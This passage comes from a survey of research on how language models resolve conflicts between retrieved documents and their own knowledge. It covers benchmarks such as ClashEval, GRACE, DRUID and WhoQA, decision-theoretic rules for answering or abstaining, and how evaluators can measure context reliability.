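These rates do not show that the models believed the sentence. A person who hears "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed it?" might also repeat the name, taking the question to be about the statement. The last column supports this reading for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which gave the sentence's answer in at most 11.8% of cases when the prompt asked for their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. These three models could still give their old answers, but had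 been using the sentence by default. Llama and DeepSeek followed the instruction much less reliably.

The last column leaves out replies that matched neither answer. The paper's breakdown by popularity, which counts every question, implies that Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the sentence on 5 of the 100 questions, and that 34 of Claude's replies, 18 of GPT-5.5's and 49 of Gemini's matched neither answer. Low figures in the last column are therefore good evidence that a model did not copy the sentence, but weaker evidence that it went back to its original answer.

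DeepSeek's result in the conversation test has a similar complication, because 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer. It followed the sentence 53.4% of the time and kept its own answer only about 21% of the time. The memorization ratio excludes replies that matched neither answer, so it is 28%, not 47%.

Commitment to an earlier answer seems to have made Claude and GPT-5.5 more resistant to contradicting context. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a reminder in the prompt does not create a real conflict for these models, while an answer in the conversation does. But only the conversation condition included the words "New source disagrees", which may have caused some of the resistance. Testing the conversation without those words would separate the two effects.

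In the conversation test, GPT-5.5, like Claude, resisted mainly on questions about popular subjects. It switched its answer on 71.0% of those questions and 94.6% of the obscure ones. (The paper's discussion attributes the 94.6% to well-known facts, but its results table lists it under obscure ones.) Llama's resistance also depended on whether its closed-book answer had been correct. With the reminder, it followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

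Some of the false sentences were absurd, which can make a model seem less responsive to context than it is. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963. An evaluator can avoid such cases by choosing replacements from the right period.

The three situations are useful for sorting experiments, but the study tested only part of the explanation. It did not compare coherent with incoherent passages, so its account of the 2021 and 2023 results relies on those papers. Most questions were about films, books and other creative works, and each condition used a single wording.

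### How the task changes the effect of a conflict

Sun and colleagues had already shown that the effect of a contradictory passage depends greatly on whether a task calls for the passage, the model's memory or both. They chose questions that each had at least two answers supported by real passages. After identifying the answer each model consistently gave, they tested the model with three kinds of passage: one that agreed with that answer, one that plausibly contradicted it and one that contradicted it absurdly. One question asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model says a boulder, a plausible alternative is the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one is a dance party.

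The model could easily copy a sentence from the passage, whatever the sentence contained. Conflict between the passage and the model's memory lowered scores more when the model had to work out an answer. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its memory. When told to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with matching passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with absurd ones.

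The 33.7% seems inconsistent with the 6.1% of cases in which GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence after a similar instruction, but the two results come from different models and different tests. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and their plausible contradictions came from sources that supported a second acceptable answer. Such a passage might reasonably sway a model more than a bare claim about a film director. A model that scores well against obvious falsehoods may therefore still score poorly against plausible text.

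Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model improved results on the task where the model should follow the passage, and worsened them on the task where it should rely on memory. Repeating the passage to the same length helped at least as much on the first task and did less harm on the second. An evaluator who changes the length of a passage should include a repeated version as a control, because the effect of repetition may otherwise be mistaken for persuasion.

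Memory can also distort the marking, because many evaluators use a language model to judge whether a written answer matches the answer key, and that model has memorised knowledge of its own. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between two people. In one example, the passage said that toothache is easy to treat at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The key was "yes", and the tested model's answer agreed with it but repeated the dangerous advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. This kind of marking error would make a model look less faithful to its context than it was. Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem, which is why Sun and colleagues used them for most of their tasks.

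### Whether invented conflicts predict behaviour with real documents

All these tests rely on passages that people selected or altered to create a conflict. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* how well such passages represent what a search engine returns. They collected 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed and retrieved up to five pieces of text for each, mostly from Google and Bing results. Two people judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. The dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

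DRUID, a dataset of real retrieved texts, was compared with two artificial datasets: CounterFact, which builds one-sentence conflicts from templates, and ConflictQA, by Xie and colleagues. Both artificial datasets assume that the passage is sufficient to settle the question, but half of the texts in DRUID took no clear position or lacked the information to settle the claim. The real texts were also longer and contained more hedging.

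Conflicts with memory were much rarer in the real data than in CounterFact, which is designed to produce them. Hagström and colleagues counted a conflict when a model's verdict without evidence was the opposite of the one the evidence supported. By this measure, 97.4% of CounterFact's supporting passages conflicted with the memory of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A score on such a test therefore shows only how a system handles the occasional case in which retrieved text contradicts the model, not its overall accuracy.

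The artificial datasets also inflated the measured use of evidence, and models moved away from what the evidence supported more often with these datasets than with real text. No single feature of a real passage, such as its length or how predictable its wording was, explained when a model would use it. Augenstein, one of the researchers behind DRUID, reports that text from fact-checking sites had more influence, perhaps because it is direct and assertive, while references to outside sources made little difference.

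DRUID is a limited guide to question answering because its task is to judge claims, many of them political, rather than to supply a name or a date. The analysis also used small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. DRUID gives good reason to doubt that percentages from artificial tests will carry over to a working system, but it can't establish the percentages for a current model reading a news report.

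Real updates also tend to mention the old answer, which entity substitution removes. A news story about Andy Burnham's appointment, for example, will almost certainly mention Keir Starmer. This difference may matter a good deal. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study of real documents by Kortukov and colleagues, which found that models updated their answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest, but were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

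An evaluator can test this with a small set of facts that changed after the model's cutoff. The model should clearly switch to the new answers, because they are true. For each fact, the evaluator first confirms that the model gives the old answer without context, then supplies an unedited article that reports the change. The evaluator then repeats the test with every mention of the old answer removed from the article, to measure how much those mentions reduce switching.

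## Deciding whom to believe when the context may be false

A conflict test shows whether a model switches to the context's answer, but not whether switching was sensible. An evaluator who wants true answers needs a standard for what the model should do when it can't tell whether a passage is an update or a falsehood.

Decision theory supplies one. It treats keeping, changing and withholding an answer as three outcomes of the same choice.

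### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is positive only if q is above 1/2. The system should therefore find its most probable answer, whichever source it came from, and give it if its probability exceeds 1/2, or abstain otherwise. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applies this rule, taken from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, to conflicts between context and memory.

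A wrong answer often does more harm than a right one does good. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and q is the probability of being right, answering scores q − L(1 − q) on average. This is positive only when q is above L / (1 + L), which is 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes including an instruction in the prompt to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the same rule, with L = t / (1 − t). Without that instruction, a model with 60% confidence lacks the information to decide whether to answer. It should answer if L is 1, but not if L is 3.

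### A worked example

Suppose a model's closed-book answers are right 60% of the time, and the context's answer is right with probability r. The two sources disagree. The probabilities are easy to calculate if we assume that the sources err independently, always agree when both are right, and always disagree when both are wrong.

Before anyone compares the answers, there are three ways to get a disagreement:

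- The context is right and the model wrong, with probability 0.4r.
- The model is right and the context wrong, with probability 0.6(1 − r).
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.4(1 − r).

These add up to 1 − 0.6r. Dividing each by that total gives its probability once the sources have disagreed.

| r | Context's answer is right | Memory's answer is right | Neither is right | Best response when L = 1 |
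|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Change |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | Withhold |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 | Keep |

The best response is to keep the answer when r is below 0.33, withhold it when r is between 0.33 and 0.71, and change it when r is above 0.71. At r = 0.5, the model is more reliable than the context, but its answer is still more likely to be wrong than right, because the disagreement is evidence against both sources.

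The switching points depend on how much the model knows and on what a mistake costs.

| Model's accuracy | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Keep if r is below | Change if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 3 | Never | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model that is right 60% of the time from memory should never give its remembered answer when the context contradicts it, because even if the context is worthless, that answer has only a 0.6 probability of being correct. The more accurate a model's memory is, the more reliable a context has to be before the model should adopt its answer.

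The assumptions can fail. An old article and an out-of-date model may both answer "Starmer", so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong sources must give the same answer, so if the sources disagree, exactly one is right. At r = 0.5, the answer from memory then has a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.43, so with L = 1 the model should keep it.

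### Why no fixed rule wins everywhere

Pham Van and Tran use the same reasoning against methods that settle conflicts in the same way wherever they are used. Let S(1) be a method's average score when the context is right, and S(0) its average score when the context is wrong. If a share r of the contexts is right, the overall score is

S(r) = r × S(1) + (1 − r) × S(0)

This is a straight line in r. The worked example gives three such lines. The table shows points per 100 questions, counting both agreements and disagreements, with L = 1.

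| r | Always follow the context | Always follow memory | Answer only if the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | −60 | 20 | 12 |

Each of the three rules scores best in one row. Someone who knows r can pick the best rule for it, so their score follows the highest line. The lines cross at 0.33 and 0.71, the same switching points as before.

A fixed rule can still be the best policy for some deployments. In this example, always following the context is best whenever r is above 0.71, so an operator whose documents are 95% reliable loses nothing by it. The argument also assumes that right and wrong contexts look the same in every deployment and that only their proportions vary. That assumption fails if one deployment uses a collection with occasional typing errors and another uses a website full of deliberate forgeries, because their wrong contexts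 also look different.

To test the prediction, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The contexts come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as an "author" link from a book to a person. Each question appears with four contexts. For a question about who wrote *The Double Helix*, they would be:

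- clean, where the graph names James Watson;
- broken, where the link to the author is missing;
- wrong branch, where the graph names somebody else, such as Vladimir Lenin;
- competing, where it names both.

The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four cases, so any difference in score comes from the context. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

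Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods on 675 questions, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives some of the Qwen results. The plain reader uses a single prompt containing the context and an instruction that neither source is automatically authoritative. USC samples several answers and picks the most consistent. Astute RAG draws on the model's own knowledge and treats retrieved text as possibly unreliable. GenRead ignores the retrieved text and has the model write a background passage instead.

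| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods did well on both clean and wrong-branch contexts. With the formula above, the two columns are enough to compare methods at any r. The plain reader beats Astute RAG only when more than about 65% of contexts are right.

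### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

One improvement is to adapt the method to each question, for instance by measuring how much the context changes the model's predictions. AdaCAD measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities are the same with and without the context and grows as the two sets differ more. The larger the divergence, the more strongly AdaCAD shifts the answer towards the context.

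However, the measure is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves it unchanged. The divergence is large if the up-to-date model gives "Burnham" a very high probability and the passage makes "Brown" likely. It is just as large if the out-of-date model gives "Starmer" a very high probability and the passage makes "Burnham" likely. AdaCAD would push both models towards the passage, which is right for the out-of-date model but wrong for the up-to-date one.

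In terms of odds, the chance that the context is right rather than the model is

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The first factor depends on how often each source is right when they conflict. The second is how much more likely the evidence is when the context is right than when the model is. If a measure has the same distribution in both cases, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

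The GRACE results fit this account. With Llama, AdaCAD's weight at the first word of the answer averaged 0.069 higher for the wrong-branch version of a question than for the clean one, so it did respond to false contexts, though weakly. But among the wrong-branch contexts, the weight was nearly the same whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375 on average) or not (0.367). Because the context was wrong in both groups, a more direct test would compare cases where only the model is right with cases where only the context is right.

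The harm is clearest on the 267 wrong-branch questions that Llama answered correctly closed-book:

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| CAD (pushes towards the context by a fixed amount) | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |

By favouring the context, AdaCAD turned abstentions into wrong answers and recovered almost none of the model's knowledge. This also gave it the highest clean score of any Llama method, 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain reader.

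In wrong-branch contexts, AdaCAD also did worst where its first-word weight was highest, scoring −38.2 in the third with the lowest weights and −79.1 in the third with the highest. This pattern disappears if the weight is averaged over every word of the answer, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) makes a related distinction between compliance, where a system just follows the retrieved text, and resolution, where it detects that the sources disagree and then chooses between them. AdaCAD can detect a conflict but has no way to choose between the sources.

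### Confidence and implausibility

Only evidence about one source at a time, either the model or the context, can favour one side. The two most studied kinds are the model's confidence in its own answer and the plausibility of the context's answer.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models on both accurate and altered web pages. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, then changed the answer in each page by controlled amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface". They kept the unedited pages in the test because a model could otherwise score well by ignoring every document.

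The table covers the questions on which exactly one source was right.

| Model | Document wrong, model right: kept its answer | Document wrong, model right: followed the document | Document right, model wrong: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
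| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

These models are two generations or more behind current ones, but they show that a model can resist false documents better without rejecting more true ones. GPT-4o followed incorrect documents almost twice as often as Claude Opus, while the two accepted correct ones equally often. The paper's summary table gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of 30.4%, exactly half the rate above, apparently because the denominator includes both groups of questions.

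Implausible values were easier to reject. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg, but the correct answer was 30 mg. It corrected itself when the page gave 30 mg and kept its answer when the page gave 3 or 300 mg, but it accepted 45 mg. A human reader would also notice that 3 and 300 mg were wrong, but an error like 45 mg could go unnoticed and cause harm.

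Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the average probability of the words in its closed-book answer. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by only 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, so even a model that was certain of its answer would often follow the document instead.

The probabilities are more useful when a program outside the model compares them. Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the closed-book answer with that of the answer given with the document. They ranked each against others of its kind, because answers copied from a document nearly always have high probabilities. Choosing the higher-ranked answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Measured as in the table, GPT-4o then followed about 21% of the wrong documents instead of 61%. But when its closed-book answer was wrong and the document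 was right, it kept its own answer about 17% of the time, up from 4%, so whether the method is worth using depends on r.

Huang and colleagues, who studied situated faithfulness (the truth-first goal), compared more ways of using confidence. Their questions came from six datasets, and half of the contexts were incorrect (r = 0.5). With a standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.9%, below its closed-book accuracy of 70.8%, so it would have done better to ignore every context.

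Researchers tried two approaches to choosing between the context and the model's own knowledge. In the rule-based approach, the model gives a confidence score for an answer, and a fixed rule uses it to pick the source. In the self-guided approach, the prompt includes a warning that the context may be wrong, and the model weighs the two sources itself.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
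|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 53.9% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Rule: use memory if confident in it, otherwise the context | 74.3% | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Rule: use the context if confident in it, otherwise memory | 62.1% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Best self-guided method | 78.1% | 69.5% | 55.7% |
| Highest possible score | 85.4% | 79.5% | 73.7% |

The last row shows the limit on truth-first scores, (1 + p)/2, where p is closed-book accuracy. GPT-4o's best method came within about 7 points of this limit. For all three models, confidence in memory was a better guide than confidence in the context, perhaps because a false passage can state its answer clearly.

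The smallest model could state the relevant facts without drawing the right conclusion from them. In one example, Llama 3 was asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years and was given a passage naming Philadelphia. Its response stated that Richard J. Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 and that it had no information about his time in any other city, but it gave "Philadelphia" as the answer.

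Huang and colleagues also show why accurate confidence isn't enough. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The decision rule requires probabilities that are calibrated and that vary from one question to the next.

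### Combining both kinds of information

Pham Van and Tran built a system meant to supply everything the rule requires. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model six times to note down facts it knows that bear on the question and the retrieved text, and count how often each note recurs.
2. Have a small trained network estimate how likely each note is to be true, and word the note to match, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
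3. Give the model the question, the unedited context and the notes. It reports what each source says and draws a conclusion.
4. Have a small classifier estimate the probability of each candidate answer, adjust it for r, and answer only if the best one exceeds 1/2.

Step 4 uses the operator's value of r to adjust the classifier's probabilities. The classifier was trained on data in which a quarter of the contexts were correct (odds of 1 to 3). If the operator says that half the contexts are correct (odds of 1 to 1), the program triples the odds of every answer that came from the context. An answer with a probability of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) rises to 67% (2 to 1), and the system gives it instead of abstaining.

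On GRACE, with r set to 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. In mixtures of clean and wrong-branch contexts, the Qwen system led the best existing method by about 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were correct and by 21 when half were. The lead disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, where following the context is the best policy.

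Most of the gain seems to come from the notes, although the paper's title credits the estimate of r. Without the notes, the Qwen system lost 21.7 points. The published scores also imply that when half the contexts were right, the system would have scored about 41 with its setting left at 0.25, compared with 37 when given the true share. So a single fixed setting would have beaten every rival over most of the range. Asking the model what it knows before it answers accounts for much of the gain. On wrong-branch questions whose answer Qwen knew, it was right 67.0% of the time with the notes, compared with 8.2% for the plain reader.

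The gains vanished in several tests:

- Housing law. Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong on 60% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. The system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. Raising r to 0.99 brought the system up to 8.8.
- GRACE-QT, a set of other question types on which the models knew little and the contexts were unaltered. The system did about as well as the best existing method.
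- ClashEval with Llama. The system scored −29.1, ahead of the plain reader's −40.2 but behind GenRead's −9.5. In this version of the test, 89% of the documents were false, which favours a method that never reads them and abstains on 62% of questions.

The theory predicts the first two cases, since a model with no knowledge has nothing to weigh against the context. The third is a calibration failure too large for correcting r to fix. The classifier was trained on graph facts, and on ClashEval's prose it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

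Facts that change were another weakness. On questions about organisations, including their chief executives and owners, the Qwen system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the context was right, because it sometimes answered from out-of-date memory instead. The out-of-date model reading about Burnham's appointment is an example. Pham Van and Tran recommend a higher r for such questions.

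The system is also not ready for high-stakes settings. With ClashEval's original documents, the Qwen version could answer 93% of the questions while keeping errors to 5% of its answers. When a tenth of the documents were false, it could answer only 16% at that error rate.

### Estimating how often contexts are right

Every version of the rule depends on r, which can't be determined from a single prompt. An evaluator has to measure or guess it, and a guess can change which system ranks first. With Llama, GenRead ranks first on ClashEval because nearly nine in ten documents are false, but it would rank last if most were true.

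One way to estimate r is to check a random sample of real contexts against reliable sources. If 80 out of 100 are right, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. In the worked example, that is just enough to justify changing the answer, since the threshold is 71%. It would not be enough if a wrong answer lost three points, because the threshold would then be 88%.

A more direct method is to sample only questions on which the context and the closed-book answer disagree, and count how often each is right. This method doesn't assume that their errors are independent. Pham Van and Tran cite one such measurement, made with a commercial search engine, in which the model was right in 47.4% of conflicts. The retrieved text was therefore right in at most 52.6% of them, so with L = 1, a system that always followed it would have scored very little on those questions.

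A single figure for r also hides differences between sources. Government pages and forum posts need separate estimates, as do facts that change and facts that don't. An estimate made last month may not hold if an attacker starts planting pages today.

If r is unknown, the evaluator can report each system's scores on right and wrong contexts separately. Anyone who can estimate r for their own documents can then put that estimate into the straight-line formula. A rough estimate may be enough. On the full set of GRACE contexts, the Qwen system's score stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 for any setting from 0.1 to 0.5.

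### Whether operators should vouch for the sources

A defender of the context-first rule can reply that the operator should vouch for the sources and the model should follow them. The operator chose the documents and knows whether they are the company's current handbook or pages from the open web. The model can check them only against its memory, which may be out of date, so a model that checks them this way will sometimes reject the updates that retrieval is meant to supply.

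The reply is sound for private and curated collections. The housing results and the losses on questions about organisations support it. It also fits questions about events after a model's training, where the model has not learned the right answer and only a better source could help. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true and a false passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.1 accepted the false answer 92.0% of the time, even though it was instructed in the prompt to resolve conflicts in favour of the answer it believed correct.

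But nobody can vouch for every page on the open web. In 2024, Google's search engine presented a forum joke and a satirical article as real advice to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Even when someone has vouched for a collection as a whole, a particular page may be out of date or contain a mistake.

A prompt that gives the passage priority can also make a model abandon correct answers. Lai and Huang compared a neutral prompt with one that told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain. On events before the cutoff, the second prompt raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. In a further comparison on later events, giving the passage priority without a check raised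 acceptance of false answers, and adding the check lowered it, so the check did not cause the increase.

On the earlier events, the opposite instruction worked better. Warning the model of misleading passages and telling it to prioritise its own knowledge restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. Simply allowing a model to abstain is a weaker safeguard, since prompted abstention often fails when passages are misleading, as Setiawan found with small models.

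The decision rule needs information from both the operator and the model, which is the better source for how confident it is in a particular answer. An operator who vouches for a collection is claiming that r is above the switching point, which in the worked example is 0.71 when L = 1 and 0.88 when L = 3. The operator is better placed than the model to make that claim and to judge how serious a mistake would be. A context-first test is therefore fair when the instructions state that the operator vouches for the documents.

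## Testing contexts whose documents disagree with one another

The decision rule compares one answer from the context with one from memory, but a search usually returns several documents, which may support different answers. Contexts with conflicting documents need their own answer key because the right response depends on why the documents disagree.

### Why documents disagree and what to answer

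*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) sorts search results into five categories and gives an expected response for each. The last column shows the number of its 458 test questions in each category.

| Category | Example question and what the search returned | Right response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer plainly, without hedging | 161 |
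| Complementary information | What does "CI" mean in the police? Confidential informant, and circle inspector | Give each answer, without presenting them as a dispute | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Yes, and no | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
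| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? 4 April 2017, and 30 May 2017 | Give the supported answer and disregard the false one | 5 |

Questions about prime ministers can fall into any of the last four categories. If a 2025 article names Starmer and an August 2026 article names Burnham, the model should answer Burnham because the earlier article is out of date. If the other page names Gordon Brown instead, the model should still answer Burnham, this time because the other page is false. A search for "Who is the Prime Minister?" might return one page about Britain and another about Australia, in which case the model should name the prime minister of each. If asked who was the best Prime Minister since the war, the model should describe the competing views.

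Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary from conflicting answers by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all of them. Someone can accept both meanings of "CI", but can't accept that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

This key is stricter than the proposal to report both answers. One response to a question about how many people have visited the International Space Station gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260. It failed because it presented an old figure as a rival claim. Another response passed by giving 279 as of March 2024 and labelling the lower figures as older.

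The answer key works only if the documents show why they disagree. The models in this test received publication dates where the search supplied them. Without dates, a model that has learned nothing about the handover would do better to give both Burnham and Starmer, each with its source.

### How often searches return conflicts

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often search results disagree on questions that should have a single factual answer. To build their dataset, QACC, they took about 1,500 questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and asked paid annotators whether the results gave different answers. The annotators found different answers for about 25% of the questions.

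Under QACC's broad definition, a question counts as a conflict if a reader who saw only result 1 would answer it differently from a reader who saw only result 2, even if the two texts don't contradict each other. Cattan and colleagues describe the QACC annotators as working from search snippets, which can mislead. In their own work, the snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different events in the company's history. Some QACC conflicts may likewise disappear when a model reads the whole page.

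Pham Van and Tran give a much higher figure, 57% of web queries, which they credit to *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, a 2026 paper by Yuan, Kong and colleagues. As Pham Van and Tran describe it, the figure is the share of queries that retrieve contradicting paragraphs, and it isn't restricted to unambiguous questions. QACC leaves out ambiguous and subjective questions, which are especially likely to produce disagreement, and counts differences between short answers rather than contradictions between paragraphs. Because the two percentages measure different things, the higher one doesn't show that conflicts became more common after 2024.

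In the test by Cattan and colleagues, the share of questions counted as conflicting depends heavily on the definition of conflict. It is 65% when complementary answers are included, 40% when they are excluded, and 15% when only outdated information and misinformation count. They chose questions likely to cause conflicts, so none of these figures estimates how often conflicts occur naturally. An evaluator who needs a rate for a particular system should sample its real queries and report each category of conflict separately.

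### Naming the conflict and responding to it

Cattan and colleagues retrieved about nine results per question and had two annotators with linguistic expertise label the type of conflict. The annotators discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed their labels. Models received the retrieved results with definitions and examples of the categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right category for 65.3% of the questions, GPT-4o for 59.2% and Qwen 2.5 72B for 53.1%. A model that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

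In a separate test, the models answered the questions, and a language model judged whether each response suited the type of conflict. The judge was right on 89 of the 100 responses that people also checked. With a plain prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% of responses were suitable. The table gives the results for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on.

| Category | Plain prompt | Prompt that names the true category |
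|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 87.9% |

The model did by far the worst on conflicting opinions, where it usually gave only one view or strongly favoured one of several. When the prompt named the category, it gave a balanced account in 87.9% of cases, which shows that it could write one, though the label may have worked mainly as a hint to be balanced. On questions with a single right answer, it often hedged without reason. A general instruction to mention disagreements could therefore improve its responses about opinions but worsen its responses to these questions.

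The test provides little evidence about how models handle misinformation, because the annotators found only five cases of it. Such cases may be rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Evaluators who want to test misinformation therefore have to add it to the context themselves.

### Tests that create the disagreement

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, found a way to create conflicts without inventing any facts. Their dataset, WhoQA, uses people and things that share a name:

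1. Group the Wikipedia entries that have the same name, such as the American president, the inventor and the jazz trombonist called George Washington.
2. Pick a property they all have, such as an occupation, and ask about it: "What is George Washington's occupation?"
3. Take a short extract from each entry that states the answer.
4. Have two people check that every extract supports its answer, and drop the question if one doesn't.

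This produced 5,152 questions with two to eight answers each. Every document is true, so Cattan and colleagues would call the answers complementary. A response counts as correct only if it includes the answers for everyone with that name. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged so that questions with two answers count as much as questions with eight.

| Model | One extract at a time | All extracts together | All extracts, with a warning and examples |
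|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

Some of the drop in the middle column is expected, because a model that has to get several answers right has more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-3.5 Turbo read each extract independently with 97.9% accuracy, it would get a whole set right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 36%, so most of the drop has another cause. The last column overstates the effect of a warning alone, because the prompt also contained worked examples.

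The scoring also gives zero to very different failures. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses from each model to questions on which it had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had declined to answer in 99% of them, often explaining that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Gemma declined in 92%, but only said there wasn't enough information. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% and often picked one answer. A user would probably find GPT-3.5's question helpful, but might never discover that Qwen had left out other answers.

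Unlike WhoQA, RAMDocs, a 2025 benchmark by Han Wang and colleagues, includes false documents and noise. Cattan and colleagues describe it as an extension of AmbigDocs, another dataset of shared names, with added machine-written misinformation and irrelevant text retrieved by search. The number of documents also varies by question. A model has to give every valid answer and reject the false ones, so it can't succeed by listing every answer it finds or by choosing only the best one.

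*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) used RAMDocs to test models with three to eight billion weights after several kinds of training. The best combination of model and training method scored only 58.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The results also give a reason to report conflicts between documents separately from conflicts with the model's memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, a training method designed for disagreeing documents scored higher than a general method on conflicts between documents (59.4 against 57.2) but lower on conflicts with memory (46.1 against 49.2).

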